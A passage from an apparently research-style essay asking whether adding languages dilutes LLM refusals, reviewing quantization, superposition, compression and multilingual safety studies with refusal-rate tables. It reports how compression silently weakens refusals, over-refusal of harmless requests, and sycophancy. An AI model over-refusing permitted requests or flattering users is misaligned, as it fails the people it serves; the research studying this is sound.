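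A larger rise in loss can also be harmless. If the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss on that word rises by 0.5 nats, six times as much as in the previous example, and the model still refuses. So even the loss on refusals alone does not directly measure the refusal rate.

The effect is weaker when a model picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. In the first case, its refusal rate would fall from 52% to 48%. Sudden changes are most likely when many requests lie close to the tipping point. This may be true in low-resource languages, as in the earlier threshold calculation based on results from Aziz and colleagues.

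### Learning the most useful skills first

Neither argument explains why a model that runs short of capacity would lose refusals in Yoruba before anything else. The quantization model might explain this. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not, and that it learns the skills it needs most often first.

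If the skills are ranked by frequency of use, the theory assumes that the k-th skill is needed in a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a constant. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of approximately

L = a + (b − a)/(α × ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α).

Here a is the loss on a prediction when the model has the necessary skill, b is the loss when it doesn't, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, so a smaller model lacks the rarest ones.

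Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from the Pythia language models. With that value, a model needs the 4,000th skill in about 1 of 100,000 predictions. If its capacity shrinks to 3,999 skills, it loses that one, and the average loss rises by about 0.00001 for each nat the skill had cut from the loss on those predictions. Losing half of all skills would raise the loss above a by about 6%, which would be much easier to notice.

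They also built an artificial task where the theory works well. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string is odd or even. Some subtasks appear much more often than others. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved within a narrow range of network sizes, but the average loss fell smoothly.

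Real language models fit the theory less well. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved gradually across several sizes, and loss dropped suddenly on only some tokens. Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual cases by assuming that several skills contribute to one prediction, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

Later work supports parts of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent when some may build on others. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues split language models' loss by groups of examples and found sudden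 improvements that the average had hidden.

None of this work tests refusals, and the theory may not apply to them. Safety training makes refusals common, so their frequency in ordinary text may not matter much. Refusing in Yoruba may not be a separate skill either, since the shared refusal direction described earlier suggests that languages use much of the same mechanism. If so, limited room for rare skills would not necessarily weaken refusals in Yoruba first.

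### Features that share space

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) offers a different account, based on how models store features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as whether a text is in Yoruba. A model with more features than dimensions can drop some of them or use superposition, which means storing several in overlapping directions.

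Two features can share a single number. Suppose feature A makes the number positive and feature B makes it negative. If only A is present, with a strength of 0.8, the number is 0.8 and the model can recover A. If both are present at that strength, they cancel out and the model detects neither. If the features appear independently, each in 1% of inputs, they cancel out in only 0.01% of inputs, so sharing causes very few errors. If each appears in half of all inputs, they cancel out in a quarter of them.

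The toy model in the paper compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of learned numbers, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of its feature. One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When most features were present at once, the model stored the five most important and dropped the other fifteen. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in shared directions, at first in opposite pairs like the one above, and eventually stored them all.

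Rarity therefore made features easier to keep in this experiment, and importance determined which ones the model dropped. The researchers made all features equally rare in each run, so they did not test whether a model drops rare features before common ones. It probably does, because errors on a rare feature add less to the average loss. A model can also drop some features when all are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes cases where this gives the lowest loss, depending on the data and the number of dimensions.

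Evidence from real language models is still indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) showed that superposition can make loss fall with model size much as it does in language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that fits to real models support a connection but that the mechanism is not yet established. As for refusals, interference from other features could weaken the signal that a Yoruba request is harmful. A shortage of Yoruba safety data would also weaken it, and we can't use the toy model to tell which is the cause.

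### What compressed models lose

Researchers can reduce the capacity of a finished model by compressing it. Pruning removes some of its parameters, and quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. (Despite the name, quantization is unrelated to the theory of Michaud and colleagues.) Unlike dilution, compression happens after training, so the model cannot rearrange what it has learned. A model that was small from the start might keep refusals that a compressed one loses.

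In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues introduced a way to find the images on which pruning changes a classifier's behaviour. They trained groups of networks with and without pruning, and recorded each group's most common answer for every image. An image counted as affected if the two answers differed, whether or not either was correct. Their work and related studies found that compression disproportionately harms performance on rare kinds of input, a harm that overall accuracy can hide.

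In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), Marchisio and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. They found that quantization affected languages differently and occasionally improved results. The effect also depends on the quantization method. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) applied a different method to Llama 3.3 70B and found no greater harm in other languages than in English, even when English text guided the choice of which parameters to store more precisely.

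In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), Xu and colleagues found that compressing a model could reduce the harmful text it produced while making its treatment of social groups more unfair, and that compression did not affect all groups equally. They recommend always reporting safety results alongside perplexity, separately for each group and dialect.

More recent work shows that rare knowledge is especially vulnerable, as both theories would suggest. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) stored four models' activations in 4 bits. Perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23%. Models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that only they knew as one that all four knew. Perplexity is also a poor guide to the size of such losses. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), two compressed models had the same change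 in perplexity, but one lost twelve times as much of the meanings of rare words as the other.

### Refusals after compression

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the clearest examples of refusals that weaken unnoticed. It compares 45 compressed versions of six models with the originals, or with the least compressed version available. In nine cases, refusals of harmful English requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while answer quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. A tenth case narrowly missed the quality limit. The table shows some of the changes in percentage points. The quality score, BERTScore, measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer.

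| Model | Compression | Quality | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K, about 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all five. However, a lack of capacity does not explain the pattern well. Q4_K_M, a different 4-bit format, uses a similar amount of memory but changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model, according to the automatic judge. The way a method rounds the parameters seems to matter more than the number of bits it keeps. The refusal direction also barely changed, with a similarity of at least 0.97 to the original in every compressed model that Kadadekar examined.

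These results come from one independent researcher, cover models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and use quality scores rather than loss. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured perplexity in 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. It compressed the stored results for earlier tokens that a model reuses, rather than the parameters. In most of the models, perplexity stayed close to its original value at settings where safety behaviour had collapsed. This is good evidence that safety behaviour can fail with little change in loss, but not that a lack of parameters caused the failure.

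Averages over several models can also hide changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless requests before compression and 19.1% after 4-bit compression, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Safety behaviours can also change independently of one another. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that compression damaged Qwen3-4B's resistance to requests for deception more readily than its refusals of severely harmful requests.

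Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, measured safety by language. They gave 315 harmful requests from MultiJail to three models in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of safe replies before and after compression to 4 bits with GPTQ:

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
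| Gemma-7B | 92.9 → 93.4 | 50.9 → 43.9 | 57.1 → 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 → 78.7 | 15.2 → 6.9 | 31.9 → 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1 → 87.0 | 81.3 → 74.5 | 81.4 → 72.3 |

Safety rates fell by an average of about 1 point in English, 7 in Korean and 9 in Arabic. The decline was easiest to miss in Qwen, whose Arabic safety rate fell by 9 points while its English rate barely changed and its score on a general conversation test rose slightly, from 70.7 to 71.3. AWQ, the other 4-bit method, did less damage but on average also affected Korean and Arabic more than English.

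However, the share of safe replies differs from a refusal rate. Al Hakim and colleagues count irrelevant and nonsensical replies separately, so some of the fall may reflect poorer Korean or Arabic rather than more harmful answers.

Another of their results suggests that the rates are easy to shift. They kept 60% of the parameters, chosen partly for their importance to safety, at the original precision. In Llama, this raised the share of safe replies in Korean to 66.1%, compared with 15.2% for the uncompressed model. This is surprising, because restoring some of the original parameters should bring a model back towards its original behaviour. Perhaps a small change was enough to make the model write usable Korean, or to make it refuse more requests of every kind. The safety tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could not detect over-refusal.

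Korean and Arabic are also not low-resource languages. The study makes it plausible that compression weakens refusals more in other languages than in English, but how much it affects refusals in Yoruba or Amharic is unknown.

### When a separate loss gives warning

Loss can reveal damage to a language if developers calculate it for that language alone. When *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) compressed Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern.

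These factors correspond to loss increases of 0.30 nats in English and 1.47 in Arabic. If the test text were 99% English and 1% Arabic, the average loss would rise by 0.31 nats, almost the same as for English alone. The average would show that something was wrong, but not that the loss had risen about five times as much in Arabic as in English.

A developer who saw the separate figures would have good reason to test the model's Arabic refusals before release. But those figures, like the loss in the ATLAS formula for adding languages, measure performance on ordinary text. They would probably not reveal a failure that affects refusals but leaves the model's other abilities in the language intact.

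### What to monitor during training

To catch that kind of failure, a developer needs to split the loss by behaviour as well as by language. One way is to keep two sets of examples in every language out of training, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of harmless requests with answers. The developer then calculates the loss on each set separately at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The loss on the first few tokens of the replies is also worth calculating separately, since those tokens often determine whether the model refuses. Comparing the probability of a refusal with that of a compliant opening would also show how close the model is to changing its reply.

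These calculations take little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. The developer also needs to give the model harmful and harmless requests in each language and count how often it refuses each kind. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks these two refusal rates across checkpoints in Arabic. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses such results to choose between checkpoints, instead of relying on training loss alone. The researchers preferred models that refused unsafe requests, still answered harmless ones, and lost little or nothing on general tests.

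If a model's true refusal rate in a language is 90%, the rate measured on 200 harmful requests has a standard deviation of about 2 points. A 2-point fall between checkpoints could therefore easily be chance, but a 10-point fall is very unlikely to be. Testing 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of 40 languages at 20 checkpoints would produce 320,000 replies, too many to judge by hand. Repeating a large training run to measure the noise in a test score is too expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise from the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run.

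A change in the wording of refusals may be an early sign that they are weakening. In Kadadekar's tests, models that refused less often also began their replies in more varied ways (r = −0.78). A score based on this and three related measures flagged all ten dangerous cases and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed models. However, Kadadekar tested the score only in English and calibrated it on these same models, so it would need recalibrating before use elsewhere.

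A model rarely refuses anything before safety training, so to test refusals during pretraining, the developer could give a copy of each checkpoint the same short safety training and then measure refusals in every language. If refusals became weaker at later checkpoints in Yoruba but not in English, something in pretraining would be making the behaviour harder to learn or transfer, even if the loss had kept falling.

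## Is this a natural experiment in how behaviours are diluted?

Differences between languages inside one model are not a natural experiment in how behaviours are diluted as a model learns more tasks, because every language shares the model with the same number of others. Comparisons between models come closer, but the models differ in several ways at once and the results conflict. On the existing evidence, a lack of text and safety data explains weak refusals in low-resource languages better than competition for capacity does.

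### What the experiment would need

To measure dilution, a researcher would have to vary the number of languages and keep everything else the same. Suppose one model learns 10 languages and another learns the same 10 plus 90 more. The two models need:

- the same number of parameters;
- the same text in each of the original 10 languages;
- the same safety data, in the same languages;
- the same order of training, with safety training last.

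The researcher would then compare selectivity in the original 10 languages. If it is lower in the 100-language model, adding languages weakened the behaviour.

The 100-language model trains for longer because the new languages' text is added to all of the original text. A control model could train for the same number of steps on only the original 10 languages, using the extra steps for more English text. If refusals in Hindi weaken in the 100-language model but not in the control, longer training is not the cause.

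A drop would still not prove that the model lacked capacity, since languages can interfere with each other even in a model with room to spare. The researcher would therefore repeat the comparison with a larger model. The table gives made-up figures for selectivity in Yoruba:

| Parameters | 10 languages | 100 languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 billion | 70 | 65 | 5 |

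Selectivity drops 15 points less in the larger model, as dilution predicts. If it fell by 20 points at both sizes, a lack of capacity would be a poor explanation.

English would be the most informative language to test because it has plenty of text and safety data, and a model can refuse requests in English without depending on cross-lingual transfer. If English refusals weakened only because the model had also learned 90 other languages, poor coverage of English could not be the reason.

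### English and Yoruba in the same model

Most studies of refusals compare languages inside one model. Such a comparison cannot measure dilution, because all the languages share the model with the same number of others. It cannot show how refusals in any of them would change if the model covered fewer languages.

The model has seen far more text and far more refusals in English than in Yoruba. Yoruba may also split into more tokens per word, and much of the model's behaviour in Yoruba has to transfer from English.

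Competition might still hurt small languages more than large ones. But refusals could be just as weak in Yoruba without any competition, because a model trained only on Yoruba would have very little text. Similarly, Conneau and colleagues found that a model trained on Urdu and six other languages did better in Urdu than an Urdu-only model.

At best, the natural variation between languages could show the effect of having less text, and even that is hard to isolate because languages with little text also have little safety data.

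### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations of the refusal gap make partly different predictions. Three of them (dilution, poor coverage and forgetting) are about causes. The fourth, that the model recognises harm but fails to act on it, describes what goes wrong inside the model, and any of the other three could produce it. The table gives each prediction, followed by how it has fared:

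| Change | Dilution | Poor coverage | Failure to act on recognised harm | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model with the same training | Gap narrows: contradicted in Apertus, weakly supported in Olmo and Llama | Gap remains: supported in Apertus and Olmo, contradicted in Llama | Gap remains although harm is detectable: untested | Gap remains: untested |
| More languages, with the same text and safety data for the old ones | Refusals weaken in the old languages: untested | Refusals in the old languages stay the same: untested | The model still detects harm where refusals weaken: untested | Refusals weaken only if the new languages come after safety training: partly supported |
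| A little safety data in the weak language | Small gain, or a loss elsewhere: mostly contradicted | Large gain in that language: supported | A few examples are enough: partly supported | Earlier refusals return quickly: untested in weak languages |
| Refusals in English as languages are added | Weaken: contradicted for safety training, untested for pretraining | Stay the same if English safety data does: untested | Stay the same: untested | Weaken if the new languages come last: supported in some models |

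The results for safety data come from the training experiments described earlier. Self-distillation removed most failures in Swahili without adding parameters or lowering test scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had run out of capacity. The few-example corrections by Aziz and colleagues closed only part of the gap, so models failing to act on harm they recognise is at most part of the explanation. Training a finished model on a new language does cause forgetting, but ordinary English data can cause it too.

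Neuwinger and colleagues provide some evidence on English refusals. Their training data in 44 languages included English, and the table shows how the models' replies to English variants of the HarmBench requests changed, in percent:

| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Harmless requests refused in English |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5.5 → 0.9 | 20.8 → 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9 → 0.2 | 6.4 → 5.8 |
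| Olmo-3-7B | 1.3 → 0.3 | 10.3 → 10.1 |

English refusals became more reliable, and none of the models refused more harmless English requests. Models of this size therefore have enough capacity to learn refusals in 43 other languages without losing them in English. However, the training also included English safety data, which could have hidden a small loss. A model trained only on the English part of the data would be a fairer baseline. The models also knew most of the languages to some extent beforehand, so the experiment provides little evidence about adding new languages during pretraining.

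### From Apertus-8B to Apertus-70B

The Apertus models allow a rare comparison of two sizes with nearly the same pretraining. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter models trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. The smaller model therefore had almost 1,900 training tokens per parameter and the larger one about 210. If limited capacity weakens refusals outside English, it should affect the smaller model more.

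The tests by Neuwinger and colleagues show the opposite. The table gives unsafe-answer rates in percent:

| Requests | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, original English | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| HarmBench, English variants | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| HarmBench, translated variants | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| WildGuardMix, original English | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| WildGuardMix, English variants | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| WildGuardMix, translated variants | 10.5 | 14.2 |

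The gap between the translated requests and the English originals widens from 1.6 to 4.5 points on HarmBench and from 6.2 to 11.0 on WildGuardMix. The English variants are a fairer baseline because they come from the same templates as the translations. Against them, the gap widens from 3.3 to 7.7 points on HarmBench and from 4.2 to 9.9 on WildGuardMix.

Random variation in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain this. On WildGuardMix, the 95% confidence intervals for the translated rates do not overlap (9.1 to 12.1 for the smaller model and 12.5 to 16.0 for the larger). On HarmBench they overlap slightly.

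The increase also didn't occur in the languages where dilution would predict it. On HarmBench, the larger model did much worse than the smaller one in Hungarian (24.0%, up from 10.4%), Croatian (21.5%, up from 11.2%) and Bulgarian (19.9%, up from 10.1%), all of which have far more text than Yoruba. The average for the five African languages hardly changed, from 10.0% to 10.4%. If the smaller model's main problem was that it had no room for languages like Yoruba and Hausa, a model almost nine times the size should have done better in them.

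There are several reasons not to read too much into this comparison:

- **Unusable replies.** The HarmBench figures include garbled replies, which a judge is unlikely to class as unsafe. If the smaller model produced more of them, it would look safer than it is. WildGuardMix excludes such replies, and the two models had almost the same share of usable ones there (85.7% and 85.3%), yet the gap still widened.
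- **Knowledge of harmful subjects.** On HarmBench, unsafe answers to requests about cybercrime rose from 8.8% to 24.9%, but those about misinformation fell from 25.1% to 11.6%. Perhaps the smaller model often tried to help with hacking but didn't know enough to write anything dangerous.
- **General caution.** Averaged over all languages, the larger model refused fewer of the harmless HarmBench requests (5.3%, compared with 10.2%). It may simply be more willing to answer outside English.
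- **Safety training.** The comparison assumes that training after pretraining had the same effect on both models. Identical data can still affect a small and a large model differently, particularly if the developers used different settings.

The choice of requests can even reverse the result. When Neuwinger and colleagues inserted local groups and institutions into HarmBench requests, unsafe answers fell from 12.2% in the smaller model to 6.0% in the larger one. With the local versions of WildGuardMix requests, they rose slightly, from 8.7% to 9.3%. Local details probably fit requests for misinformation better than requests for malicious code, which could explain why the larger model did so well on the local HarmBench requests.

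### Other model families

Two other families in the same study show the narrowing that dilution predicts. The table gives HarmBench rates in percent, with English variants as the baseline:

| Smaller and larger model | English | All or translated | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B → Apertus-70B | 6.8 → 5.3 | 10.1 → 13.0 | 3.3 → 7.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 1.3 → 0.2 | 21.5 → 13.7 | 20.2 → 13.5 |
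| Llama-3.1-8B → Llama-3.3-70B | 9.9 → 8.0 | 15.9 → 5.3 | 6.0 → −2.7 |

(The averages for the smaller Olmo and Llama models include English as one of 60 languages, which makes little difference.)

These comparisons are weaker than the one for Apertus, because the larger Olmo and Llama models are also newer versions, and their developers may have changed the safety training. The results for the smaller models also come from a later run with different rules for unusable replies. But the change of run probably isn't the main reason the gap narrowed, because Apertus-8B appeared in both runs and its gap differed by only 1.5 points.

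Changing the training without changing the model's size can also have a large effect. Apertus-v1.5-8B gave far fewer unsafe answers to translated requests than the earlier Apertus-8B, although it hardly improved in the African languages and refused harmless requests more often. Eight billion parameters were evidently enough to greatly reduce unsafe answers in the other languages.

### Olmo's large gap

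Neuwinger and colleagues compared eight leading models on HarmBench, and Olmo-3.1-32B had the largest gap, at 13.5 points. If Olmo learned few languages, that gap would be hard to explain by dilution, because there would be little competition between languages to cause it. Neuwinger and colleagues do not report how much of Olmo's training text was in languages other than English, but the training data is public, so researchers can measure the share.

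If the share is very small, competition between languages for space cannot explain the gap. The more likely reason would be that Olmo learned just enough Greek or Albanian to answer a harmful request but had too few examples to learn to refuse it. Its rates fit this reasonably well. It gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of requests translated into French and 2.5% of those translated into Spanish, which both share much vocabulary with English, but to 25.8% of those translated into Albanian. If the share is substantial, we can learn little about dilution from the comparison.

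Even then, the gap would exaggerate Olmo's weakness in other languages. Its rate of unsafe answers to translated HarmBench prompts (13.7%) is almost the same as that of Apertus-70B (13.0%), and its rate on translated WildGuardMix prompts is lower than Apertus's. Olmo has a larger HarmBench gap mainly because it almost never gives unsafe answers in English. A developer could therefore narrow a model's gap by making it less safe in English, so a comparison between models needs both the English and translated rates.

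Comparing models by the number of languages they learned does not support the dilution explanation either. Apertus covers 1,811 languages, roughly ten times as many as BLOOM, Aya or Qwen3, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues single out as unusually multilingual open models. Yet Apertus-8B has a much smaller gap than Olmo-3.1-32B, a model four times its size. Qwen3.5-27B, a successor to Qwen3, has almost no gap. But these models also differ in their safety training, their data and much else, so a comparison between developers is not clean evidence for or against dilution.

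### Studies that vary the number of languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment, described in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model whose developers had not optimised it for safety. They fine-tuned six copies, each on one language (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic or Russian), using a mix of general and safety data. They then merged the copies into a single model with the same number of parameters as each copy.

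The merging method, TIES, compares how each copy changed a parameter. It ignores small changes, checks whether most of the remaining copies raised or lowered the parameter, and averages the changes in that direction. Suppose the English copy raised a parameter by 0.4, the French copy raised it by 0.2 and the Spanish copy lowered it by 0.5. Two of the three raised it, so TIES raises it by 0.3 and discards the Spanish change.

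Merging only the English, French and Spanish copies worked better than merging all six, by about 2 percentage points on safety and 6 on general performance. The safety score was the relative reduction in harmful answers compared with the original Aya model, and the general score was how often GPT-4 rated the merged model's answers better than the original's. Aakanksha and colleagues interpret the result as some evidence of interference between languages.

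The behaviour weakened as the number of languages grew and the model stayed the same size, which looks like dilution, but the kind of languages changed too. The researchers chose the first three because they are closely related, then added Hindi, Arabic and Russian. Merging can also weaken the behaviour, even if the model has plenty of unused capacity, because with more copies each one has less influence on the average and the method has more conflicting changes to discard.

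Another result from the same experiment is evidence against a lack of capacity. The model made by merging all six copies gave up to 6.6% fewer harmful answers than one trained on all six languages together, and its general score was up to 3.8 points higher. Both models were the same size and learned from the same data. The jointly trained model could therefore have been safer without more parameters, but the way the researchers combined the languages limited it.

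The study also does not report what happens to English refusals as pretraining adds languages, and includes no low-resource languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* varies the languages in the safety data, so it mainly tests coverage. The pretraining studies by Foroutan and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues vary the number of languages much more carefully, but they do not measure refusals. None of these studies both varies the number of languages cleanly and measures refusals in each language.

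### The case for dilution

The best argument for dilution starts with the competition between languages in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues compared the loss of multilingual models with that of single-language models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The penalty grew as they added languages and shrank as they made the models larger. This competition may affect refusals especially. A model learns refusals mostly in English and can use them in Yoruba only if it connects the two languages well, so a model with too many languages for its size might lose that connection before it loses basic Yoruba. The smaller gaps in the larger Olmo and Llama models fit this explanation, and so does Shah and colleagues' finding that sycophancy rises as much on harmless topics as on dangerous ones.

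The main difficulty is that the two effects are strongest in different languages. The curse of multilinguality mostly hurts languages with plenty of text, while those with very little often benefit from sharing a model. Longpre and colleagues found that multilingual training increased the compute needed to reach a given loss most for English, probably because English gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Refusals, however, are weakest in languages with little text. If the refusal gap were simply the same effect, adding languages should weaken refusals most in English and often strengthen them in Swahili.

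This isn't decisive, because a model's general performance in Swahili could improve while the connection to its English refusals gets worse. Performance in some low-resource languages, such as Urdu and Pashto, also seems to suffer when they share a model with other languages. Both points justify running the experiment, but neither shows that dilution has occurred. Poor coverage explains the same pattern without assuming an effect that nobody has measured, and adding safety data has repeatedly improved refusals without a larger model.

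A weaker form of the hypothesis is more plausible. Languages share a fixed training budget as well as a fixed number of parameters, so a developer who adds languages without adding data leaves fewer examples for each one. Refusals could then weaken even in a very large model. The remedy would be more examples, so this version of dilution is hard to distinguish from poor coverage.

### How far languages resemble other tasks

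Even if the ideal experiment found that adding languages weakens refusals, we would not know whether adding other tasks, such as programming or medical advice, has the same effect. Researchers often treat languages as tasks. Longpre and colleagues borrow the terms "transfer" and "interference" from research on models that learn several tasks at once, and Aakanksha and colleagues describe safety as another task a model can learn.

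But languages are unusually similar tasks, unlike chemistry and chess, where learning one helps little with the other. A request for a phishing email means the same thing in English and Swahili, so a model can reuse most of what it knows about phishing. The shared refusal direction described earlier suggests that it can also reuse part of the refusal mechanism.

Aziz and colleagues found a clear example of this sharing. They adjusted a classifier of harmful requests with examples from one low-resource language and tested it on the others. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms:

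| Model | Tested on the same language | Tested on other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

In Gemma, examples from another language were almost as useful as examples from the target language. This effect was much weaker in Llama, so the amount of sharing depends on the model. The harmless requests in this test were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, so the test may overstate transfer on difficult cases.

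This sharing makes the number of languages a poor measure of how much a model has to learn. Adding Portuguese to a Spanish model gives it much less to learn than adding Thai. Longpre and colleagues tested how well versions of their scaling law predicted loss for language mixes not used to fit it. A version that counted all text in other languages together explained 66% of the variation. Giving separate weights to the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target language raised this to 82%. Researchers studying dilution would therefore have to vary which languages they add as well as how many, or they could mistake the effect of a few unhelpful languages for an effect of the number of languages.

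Another difference is that a new task can conflict with refusing in a way that a new language does not. Training a model to be helpful rewards it for answering, while safety training sometimes rewards it for declining. Aakanksha and colleagues varied the share of safety data in the training mix. In the table, "harm" is the relative reduction in harmful answers and "general" is the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers, both in percent:

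| Share of safety data | Harm, supervised training | General, supervised training | Harm, DPO | General, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |

Adding safety data made the model safer but less helpful with supervised training, whereas with DPO it made the model both safer and more helpful. So even where two goals seem to conflict, the trade-off may depend on the training method as well as the model's capacity.

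Experiments with languages could underestimate or overestimate how much other tasks dilute a behaviour, and it is hard to say which. They could underestimate it because languages share so much meaning and rarely require opposite behaviour. They could overestimate it because a new language adds thousands of words and a new grammar, while a task such as summarising text mostly uses skills the model already has.
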